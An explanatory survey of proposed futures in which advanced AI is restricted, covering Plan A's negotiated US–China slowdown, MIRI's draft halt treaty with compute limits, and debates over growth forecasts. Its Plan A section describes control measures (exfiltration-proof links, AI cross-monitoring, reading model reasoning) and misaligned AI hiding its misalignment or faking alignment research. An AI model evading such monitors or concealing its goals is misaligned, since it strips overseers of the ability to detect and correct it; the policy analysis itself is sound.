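# Futures in which advanced AI is restricted: what they look like and what they trade away

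## What is meant by a world that restricts AI?

A restricted world is a future in which states or regulators deliberately limit artificial intelligence (AI) to less than developers could technically build or deploy. In an unrestricted world, developers and states build and deploy AI as fast as technology, money and rivalry allow. A restriction can be a treaty, a licence or a ban on certain research, and it can last for months or decades.

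Since 2025, several groups have worked out such futures in detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also called Plan A after its subtitle, is a story in which the United States and China slow AI down together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, contains a draft treaty that would stop the advance of AI towards superintelligence. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, an American policy research organisation, models how much slower an economy would grow if AI never became more than an assistant to people.

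### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It describes the size of a change and leaves open which abilities would cause it, so it is easy to accept but hard to test. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like in practice. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because it sounds similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

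Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Definitions vary slightly. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) requires AI to surpass humans only in virtually all economically relevant domains. A treaty would have to specify which of the two it bans. Transformative AI need not be superintelligent. A system that did most office work about as well as people do could transform an economy. Plan A relies on this difference, permitting transformative AI while postponing superintelligence.

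Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Because the term is relative, a rule about "frontier AI" applies to different systems every year unless it includes a numerical threshold. Many proposals therefore set a capability ceiling, the highest level of AI ability that an agreement permits at a given time.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations performed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a four followed by 24 zeros), four times the limit they propose.

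Compute is the usual point of control because it is the one ingredient of AI that is hard to copy or hide. Algorithms and data can be sent over a network in minutes, but chips have to be manufactured. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that only a few companies design AI chips (Nvidia in the United States, Huawei in China) and only a few factories make them (TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States, SMIC in China). Most of the chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Frontier development takes thousands of these chips at once, so an inspector who knows where they are can tell roughly who could be doing it.

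### Forecasts, explorations, recommendations and models

A date or percentage in this literature means little unless the reader knows what kind of document it comes from. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts scenarios by whether their user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Writers on AI have produced all three kinds, as well as economic models that fit the scheme less well.

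A forecast describes what its authors expect to happen. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published one as a story called AI 2027. Rodriguez and Cox summarize its ending as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Readers can check a forecast against events. The essay *Introducing Plan A* credits AI 2027 with foreseeing the quick rise of coding agents in early 2026, but the essayist co-wrote AI 2027 and is not a neutral judge.

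An exploratory scenario describes a possible future without predicting it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, builds its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions about the world. One asks whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Another asks whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict AI models above some threshold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It said it left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because they were less relevant to policy, not because they were unlikely. The number of scenarios that include a treaty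 therefore doesn't show how likely a treaty is.

Plan A reads like AI 2027, but it describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It assumes that the American government chooses wisely, while other governments, including China's, act as Plan A expects they naturally would. Its date of 2040 for superintelligence is therefore a target. Plan A also forecasts that superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and 2030 is the date to judge it by as a forecast.

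Sytsma's report belongs to the last kind, a model with stylised cases. He compared two extremes, a Tool World in which AI only assists people and an Agent World in which it can replace them, and calculated that Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. Sytsma states that neither world is a prediction. He also calls the direction of the result unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as one where research is limited by how fast the human population grows. The simulations are informative about the size of the gap under given assumptions.

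Figures also get reused in different kinds of documents, where they tend to look firmer than they did originally. The AI Futures Project judged, in a worked example, that a country six months behind in AI would need about 12 months to catch a rival that had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two powers, uses both numbers as inputs and warns that they are not estimates. Combining them with assumed costs and national payoffs, the model finds that both sides would willingly keep a pause for 18.9 months. The decimal comes from the algebra, and the inputs are round numbers that somebody found plausible.

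### What is limited, by whom, and for how long

The narrowest restriction would prohibit only superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), a public appeal organised by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, calls for such a prohibition. But nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues make the broader point that the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A workable rule therefore has to limit something that people can observe before those abilities appear.

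Regulators could restrict AI by its autonomy, permitting tool AI, which assists people with tasks, and forbidding systems that act on their own as general replacements for people. Sytsma's Tool World is a looser notion because it covers AI that is never *able* to replace people as well as AI that is never *allowed* to, and only the second case is a restricted world. Regulators could also limit the size of training runs, which has the great advantage of being measurable. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

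A limit on compute alone, however, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. They therefore also propose restricting research into better algorithms, a step they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. Widening the rule in this way closes the loophole, but it also restricts far more work that would have done no harm.

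The simplest arrangement is for a national government to impose the limit. Gan describes a version taken from the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors estimate the risk of each company's systems and the government caps it. But a country that restrains only its own companies may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Plan A therefore relies on the United States and China acting together, with other countries brought in later as something close to observers. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state bound, because they think the next developer in line would probably catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries were restricted. Their treaty would still put an executive council of the United States and China in charge at the start, so the two proposals differ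 more over which countries are bound than over who decides.

The duration of restrictions has received the least attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers agreements that have no provision for ending, that run for a fixed term with a vote on renewal, that let a single state withdraw after giving notice, or that loosen once a council of experts finds that the danger has fallen. All of these have drawbacks. For example, developers who expect a fixed term to lapse can spend it preparing to advance quickly once it ends, and an expert council may weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for what follows, with withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances.

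These choices produce two main designs for an agreement. A negotiated slowdown lets AI advance under a jointly set and monitored limit. A halt stops frontier development until stated conditions are met. The designs overlap somewhat, because Plan A, a negotiated slowdown, includes a pause. In Gan's summary, the two powers agree in 2029, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose has no set end date and could last decades.

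### Why some people want restriction and others oppose it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), another MIRI work, names four dangers. Humanity could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Malicious or careless people could use AI to make biological weapons. Great powers could go to war over AI. And a regime or small group could use it to entrench itself permanently; Scher and colleagues imagine one to ten people controlling the most powerful technology. The people behind Plan A think speed makes all of these dangers worse. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one.

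The likelihood of these dangers is a matter of opinion, but concern about them is not fringe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people drawn from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can outperform people at every task.

Opponents' first objection is that the world would lose growth and cures for disease. Even *Introducing Plan A*, which favours the plan, says that preventing technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets". Others fear the power the state would need to enforce the restrictions, since it would have to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this risk but argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate power more. Their own institute's ratings only partly support them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in as "mid" for a halt,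 which is lower than for an American national project but no lower than for light regulation.

Another concern is that rivals might not stop developing advanced AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank: shortly after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by over $53 billion. But the paper uses game theory to argue that self-interest could still lead states to a moratorium.

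Much of this disagreement is about a technical question: whether developers will learn to make very capable AI reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem) before they build it. Sytsma's estimate of lost growth assumes that they will, while Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course they won't. The large benefit and the large danger therefore belong to different futures, so a reader cannot subtract one from the other.

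### The main scenarios and drafts

| Scenario or draft | Author and date | Kind of document | What it limits | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Recommendation written as a story | AI ability, under a jointly raised ceiling | Agreement in 2029; pause from 2035 to 2040 |
| Draft international agreement | Scher and colleagues (MIRI), November 2025 | Draft treaty with commentary | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Until conditions are met, potentially decades |
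| Off Switch and Halt | Barnett and Scher (MIRI), May 2025 | Research agenda with four scenarios | Development and deployment of frontier AI | Until there is justified confidence in safety, potentially decades |
| Tool World | Sytsma (RAND), October 2025 | Economic model with stylised cases | AI that replaces workers or researchers | No end date; simulations cover 2025 to 2045 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Public appeal | Superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
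| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* | Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Exploratory scenarios | Models above an agreed threshold, in futures with a treaty | None in the definition of the treaty |
| Agreement with staged exit | Finke, July 2026 | Policy analysis | Compute per training run | Fixed first period, then conditions set by a new organisation |
| Pause between two powers | Gan, 2026 | Game-theoretic model | Frontier development in both countries | None planned; 18.9 months sustainable in the main example |

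## What does a negotiated slowdown look like?

The fullest account of a negotiated slowdown is Plan A, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published on 9 July 2026. Its story runs year by year from 2027 to 2040. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consulting firm, Hamamoto (2026) points out that the six recommend the policy but treat its effects as a prediction. Readers can therefore judge the story's growth rates and job losses as forecasts of what would happen if American presidents chose as wisely as the story assumes.

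### From crisis to agreement, 2027 to 2029

The story opens in an America with two workforces, one of people and one of AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project, told the law and national security publication Lawfare that the numbers get very large even if today's exponential trends slow down.

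This becomes a crisis because AI companies are about to automate AI research. Once AI systems can run experiments and train their successors, each generation may speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The scenario predicts that this will lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise. American officials in the scenario would like to slow down but believe China would carry on and overtake them.

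In the story, the new American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China accepts. Only the Americans are written as wiser than in real life, so China needs a believable reason to agree. Its leaders worry about unemployment, unrest and loss of control much as the Americans do, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. China is also behind, and Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that an enforced tie would suit the country that is losing. That seems right, but only while Chinese leaders believe they are losing. If they expected to catch up within a year, a tie would offer them much less.

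During the first year, both countries declare their AI hardware and stop all new training. Companies may still run their existing models for customers, which is called inference. Most of the world joins by the end of 2029, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

The 2030 date for superintelligence reflects Larsen's median forecast when the project began. Kokotajlo, a co-author, has a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of his interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If he is right, the 2029 negotiations would start after the automation they are meant to prevent.

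Kokotajlo also now regrets that nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He told Lawfare that serious regulation at home would probably make a deal easier, because the United States could then show China a working version of what it proposes. Chinese developers also rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published some tentative domestic options, including a temporary pause. Another option, Hamamoto reports, would require companies to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety work that others can inspect.

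### Who may build AI, 2030 to 2035

Training resumes in 2030, mostly at the companies that do it now, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They can still sell their products. Each country, not a world regulator, regulates its own companies, and other countries can check what those companies are doing.

The biggest change is the loss of secrecy. Companies may train new models only in monitored data centres, and they must publish nearly everything about how they do it. Customers keep their privacy because their questions go to separate data centres, where the connections between chips are too slow for efficient training. Kokotajlo calls this arrangement "total research transparency". He expects it to let outside scientists spot a dangerous training method while it is in use. He also expects it to make it hard for a company to build a chatbot with a hidden agenda, such as quietly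 nudging 100 million users towards the boss's favourite candidate. Companies also can't stay far ahead if they can't hide their methods, so in the story dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

Kokotajlo particularly wants those companies to be in several countries. He told Lawfare that ten competing companies in one country could become a monopoly overnight if its government nationalised them.

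A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wondered why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies in the story. It has the legal powers to do so, and would have strong motives if it believed superintelligence was near. The reader also doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership. The story's assumption that American leaders act wisely explains why there is no takeover, but this is a large assumption, which includes restraint by whoever wins the elections of 2032 and 2036.

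The United States and China raise the capability ceiling together and at the same rate. AI systems pass through the human range in about five years instead of perhaps one. The Consortium also tries to get more of its progress from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has spread. New data centres have self-destruct switches in case the agreement collapses. The preference for hardware is in tension with the publication of all research, since any better algorithm a company finds becomes available to everybody.

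Other countries have little say, but in return for following the rules they receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and part of the wealth. Alexander considers their participation a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Hamamoto gives the split of compute and robots as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. Most of that last share goes to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories, so a poor country with none of these would have to rely on the generosity of others.

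### What the pause is for, 2035 to 2040

In 2035 the best AI systems match or surpass top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. The pause is mainly meant to allow time to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds smarter systems.

This level was chosen for two reasons. Systems of about human ability still resemble today's, so the methods that roughly work now may roughly work for them. If those methods fail, people should still be able to contain the systems, which they could not do with a superintelligence. AI researchers call this containment "control", meaning precautions that work even if the AI is hostile.

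The precautions in *Introducing Plan A* include network connections so slow that copying a model out of a data centre would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything a model does and report anything suspicious to people, who can also read the model's written reasoning. Researchers create a few untrustworthy models in sealed conditions to see what they try. If a system escapes, the plan is to bargain with it before treating it as an enemy.

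The research then faces a bootstrapping problem: an AI that isn't aligned might fake its alignment research, and its human supervisors might not notice. The early work therefore aims only for systems honest enough to do safety research in good faith. For the work that follows, Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years. In the best case, this effort would replace present-day AI with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour researchers could prove.

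How much of this is realistic depends on the first step. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as saying that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to do the research. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years, provided that they are already aligned and not deceiving anyone. But meeting those conditions is a large part of what the research is supposed to achieve. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose response appears in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people and AI systems working together to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest finding would probably be that modern methods cannot safely produce superintelligence, and that people would press on anyway. He still sees some value in the attempt, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

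Besides doing technical research, people have to decide which values the systems should have, and how far AI should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on its own. Alexander expects no agreement on this. Countries, companies or individuals would give their systems their own values, and the systems would then bargain with one another over any conflicts.

By 2040 in the scenario, researchers trust their AI systems enough to hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Over time people hand over so many institutions and machines to AI that they could no longer shut the systems down if they wanted to. Superintelligence follows soon after.

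Alexander says the authors put the last step in 2040 for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them. He thinks waiting would do little harm by then, because trustworthy AI would already be preventing wars and coups. But this makes the handover the irreversible decision, and people make it because they trust systems of about human ability. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while the authors were writing it, would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the authors would too.

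### The economy and daily life

The slowdown limits how fast AI's abilities improve but hardly slows the economy. A company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has the chips, so output grows rapidly even if those abilities stay fixed.

| Quantity | Figures from July 2026 | Hamamoto's reading of the text in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | About 85% by 2032–33 (Rodriguez and Cox) | About 50% in 2032 |
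| Citizen's dividend per person per year | $25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035 (*Introducing Plan A*) | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035 |
| Americans in paid work | 8% in 2036–37 (Rodriguez and Cox) | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 |

The columns differ partly because the story is still being revised, and they may also use different definitions of employment. For comparison, the American economy usually grows by about 3% a year.

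Such growth worries governments in the story. In Alexander's example, an American economy growing by 150% a year would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years over a Chinese economy growing by 100%, and could then crush it. Members of the Consortium therefore limit growth to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute. They also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, where inspectors from all sides can make sure that nobody turns a cure for cancer into a biological weapon. The zones also keep 200-storey factories out of people's neighbourhoods.

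Companies pay for their permits for compute and robots, and most of the money goes to American adults as the citizen's dividend. The government ties the payment to compute because the prices of most other things are collapsing. The dollar amounts are adjusted for that fall in prices but are still hard to interpret. An economy that doubles every year is four times as large after two years, but the dividend in Alexander's account grows 64-fold between 2033 and 2035. In the October figures it grows about 22-fold in three years, when output could grow at most eightfold. The government may be collecting a rapidly rising share of output, or the difference may come from how compute is converted into dollars. Either way, an American with $1 million a year in this story is not simply twenty times richer than one with $50,000 today, partly because land becomes more expensive when robots can't make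 more of it.

The reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement also quotes a footnote about the project's economic model, in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s and the average person's real wealth rises by a similar amount. That is roughly 70% growth a year, which fits the rates in the table. But the gains differ widely between countries. Hamamoto reports that dividends outside the United States average $1,200 when Americans receive $45,000, and $9,000 when Americans receive about $1 million. The project calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't claim that it is fair. The gap weakens the project's hope of spreading the power of AI widely, at least in terms of income.

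For most Americans, daily life is comfortable and strange. Robots build new apartment blocks within a few years, and almost anybody who wants a good home can have one. AI is an ordinary commodity with many competing suppliers, and Kokotajlo compares the published information about each system to the ingredients label on food. He is much less sure about social life. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he said that today's political factions would probably disappear and that new ideologies, many of them devised by AI, would replace old ones. People would still think at their usual speed, which would slow social change, but they would talk constantly to assistants that think a hundred times faster.

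The plan also depends on voters choosing well throughout. In it, AI forecasters earn public trust by being right, and voters and politicians then listen when the forecasters explain which policies will end badly. Alexander calls this part of the plan a pleasant fantasy.

### Why not faster or slower?

The case against going faster starts with a list of dangers. Kokotajlo lists nearly the same ones as Barnett and Scher, adds job loss, and puts loss of control first. A short delay would do little to reduce the risk of losing control, and a country that slowed down alone could do so for only a few months before losing its lead.

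Kokotajlo thinks months are too few, for several reasons. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a clever misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, and by then it would be too late to learn from the failure. There are also many steps between present systems and superintelligence, and researchers may have to stop and redo several of them. Safety probably also takes extra time, just as seat belts add to the price of a car. Kokotajlo isn't certain that even a decade would be enough.

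The authors don't ask for a fifty-year slowdown, mainly because they expect the agreement to collapse eventually, as arms control treaties have, so the world should get what it wants from the deal within a decade or two. Inspectors would also miss a little hardware. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5% and says the authors calculate that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with it. Better chips and algorithms might also one day put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory, where inspectors could hardly find it.

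Alexander adds an argument against indefinite delay that isn't in the main text. AI might protect the world from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and falling birth rates. As alignment research advances, the danger from AI falls while these other dangers accumulate. He thinks further delay will begin to do more harm than good decades, rather than centuries, from now.

These arguments support a pause of some years, but they don't show that the proposed schedule is better than others. The length of the safe period depends on how fast a hidden project could advance and how long two rivals would tolerate inspection, and nobody has measured either. A reader who thinks the agreement would last fifty years, or that alignment is twice as hard as the proposal assumes, could accept the arguments and still want a longer pause.

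Alexander also has a reply to people who dislike slowdowns in general. He says that the plan's slow world would move faster than the fast world most enthusiasts imagine, so someone who hopes for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035. On this view, the plan postpones only superintelligence and gives up almost nothing that an ordinary optimist wants, but this depends on the growth figures being right.

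### Are the growth figures believable?

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026), an American Enterprise Institute analyst who normally argues for faster growth, doesn't believe them. He argues that if one key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers may reasonably dismiss the rest. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a single year, notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country, and questions whether people would accept a collapse in employment.

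Most published forecasts support his view. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023 that are fairly optimistic by economists' standards. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. Even AI companies' figures tend to be far below Plan A's. In "extreme change", the most dramatic scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030, a smaller gain over several years than Plan A brings in one.

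Forecasts of AI's effect on growth nevertheless vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others consider growth above 30% a year plausible. Forecasts this far apart usually start from different premises, and here the premises are easy to find.

Economists who expect little from AI tend to think about weak links. If a job has ten steps of equal length and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the job still takes a tenth of the time, and no further improvement in those nine steps will shorten it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to this idea and uses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti as its example. With such bottlenecks, output would be about 4% higher by 2040,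 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

Kokotajlo removes the bottleneck by assuming machines that can replace people at practically everything, including physical work, at much lower cost. Factories can then produce new workers, and the working population doubles at least once a year, whereas human populations take decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion by supposing that free robots and AI replaced every worker, so that only physical limits would constrain growth. A May 2026 revision modelled the robot and computing industries more realistically and produced moderately lower growth rates.

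Simple arithmetic shows that the figures in Plan A are consistent with each other. Hamamoto reports that machines do about 20% of all labour, measured by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. If people kept doing the same amount of work, the total would be 1.25 times the human part in 2032 and 6.7 times in 2035. Total labour would therefore grow more than fivefold in three years, or about 75% a year. (People in the story work less and less, which would lower the figure somewhat.) So anyone who accepts the pace of automation should not be surprised by growth of 50% or more. The doubtful claim is that machines could go from doing a fifth of the work to doing most of it in three years. That would require building the robots, the factories that make them and the power stations that run them, and these may well be the bottlenecks.

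Andy Masley, who reviewed the story before publication, says he has no idea whether its assumptions are right, but he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what follows from them. The authors say they are uncertain about the exact numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls the projections too optimistic but not crazy, and argues that the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller.

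The dividend depends on the growth rate, but inspections, published research and a shared ceiling do not. With modest growth, there would probably be fewer job losses to compensate for. The bad case is one in between, where AI replaces many office workers but a shortage of robots keeps output from rising much. Millions of people would then need a dividend that the country could not easily afford. Alexander's reply to enthusiasts would also fail, because a slow world with ordinary growth might be poorer than a fast one.

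### If AI progress stalls

Some critics reject the premise that superintelligence is near. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the plan so implausible that he wasn't sure where to begin. He describes a deep disagreement between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which takes the plan seriously, agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan and say so plainly.

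On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one reader remarked that the best preparations for superintelligence differ greatly from those for an AI that behaves like a normal technology, and asked what would happen if the plan prepared for the wrong one. Another answered that slowing AI would then delay useful inventions for no reason, while falling birth rates and weak productivity continued to do damage. Alexander had already more or less conceded the point, writing that if AI is only going to bring a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't much matter.

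Kokotajlo mainly replies that a stall is unlikely. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, he points out that people have repeatedly said current methods were about to stop making progress, and that each obstacle they named was overcome within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects this to matter less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. When Lawfare raised evidence that AI is still poor at coming up with original research ideas, he answered that even the AI systems in AI 2027 couldn't do this before the middle of 2027. His median forecast was 2027 when he began writing that scenario, moved to 2030 in late 2025, and has since come down to about 2028.

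Plan A would do less harm if AI progress stalled than its critics suggest. A capability ceiling doesn't restrict developers who can't reach it, and the story's government acts only after AI has become the dominant issue in politics. But the agreement would do some harm however slowly AI advanced, because it begins by halting all new training and then requires companies to publish the methods that give them an advantage over competitors. If progress stalled soon after 2029, the world would have accepted both measures for very little protection.

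## What does a complete halt look like?

Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts before it pauses. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, would stop development much earlier. Scher and colleagues want states to act before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because they think superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. They believe their limits would be technically sufficient if states adopted them today, but say the political will to do so doesn't exist yet.

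Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence. Because nobody knows which step would be the last, it also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system for that, so if a developer exceeds the limits without permission, members presume that it is aiming for superintelligence, whatever the developer says.

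### What the draft bans, monitors and leaves free

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running a model from before the agreement | Free, but large chip clusters must be in monitored sites |
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
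| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning chips equal to 16 Nvidia H100s or fewer | Free |
| Owning a larger cluster | Only in a declared, monitored site |
| Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis | Free |
| Research on stronger general AI, cheaper training or better AI chips | Controlled or banned |

The H100 is a data-centre chip with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make a cluster the size of a well-funded university laboratory's.

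The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about four years to reach the main training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who wanted to exceed it sooner would need a cluster large enough that the law requires its owner to declare it. The lower limit of 10²³ operations on further training is easier to evade, because somebody with a copy of an existing model could reach it in about five months on the same sixteen chips, without having to declare them. The draft also caps a cluster's memory, which would make this difficult with the largest models but probably not with smaller ones.

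Scher and colleagues call their limits best guesses. They set them low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already took more than ten times as much compute as the draft would allow. Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time, so the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten them immediately in an emergency, for thirty days at a time.

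Three invented cases show how the rules work. In the first, a company runs a chatbot that it trained with 10²⁵ FLOP before the agreement. The company can keep serving customers if its data centre is a monitored site where inspectors can check that the chips are being used to answer questions and not to train new models. Its engineers can also write better instructions for the chatbot, since this doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set by training. They can train it further to update its knowledge, but they need approval to use more than 10²² FLOP and must stop at 10²³, which is 1% of the original training compute.

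This freedom depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if developers had already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm when used, an agreement would also have to restrict its use, with more invasive controls. The same would apply to a system that could automate much of AI research. A halt therefore becomes harder to design with each new generation of models.

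In the second case, a group of hospitals wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP to find tumours in scans. This would take about nine days on 256 H100s at a monitored site. The hospitals first have to report their code and the amount of compute, and let the technical body's staff examine the data under supervision. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft, both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the copies look alarming. The hospitals can use only methods on an approved list, so they could not try a promising new technique, even though their model only looks for tumours.

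In the third case, the chatbot company wants to train a successor with 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a hundred times the limit, and safety testing would not make it legal. Training it secretly on sixteen H100s would take about 400 years. The company could look for an algorithm that achieves the same result with far less compute, but the draft restricts that research too.

The research rules are broad because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training to about a seventh, roughly two years' progress at once. An approach unrelated to present methods might need so little compute that monitoring chips would not reveal it. The draft therefore also restricts work on training across scattered computers, on more efficient AI chips and on ways to manufacture them. Only thousands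 or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted AI research, so it is feasible to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues hope the rules will do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic for chip manufacturing, because many of the same factories and methods also produce processors for phones and ordinary computers.

### Who joins and who decides

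The draft is open to every state, and Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly all of them. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and might face sanctions. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council. They would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto a proposal from the technical body.

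The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, carries a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft sets the same limits on compute but distributes power quite differently. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have seats, and the other states elect ten more. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the rest of the council could outvote the United States and China together. Smaller countries would probably consider this fairer, but the United States and China, which have the most to give up, would have less reason to sign.

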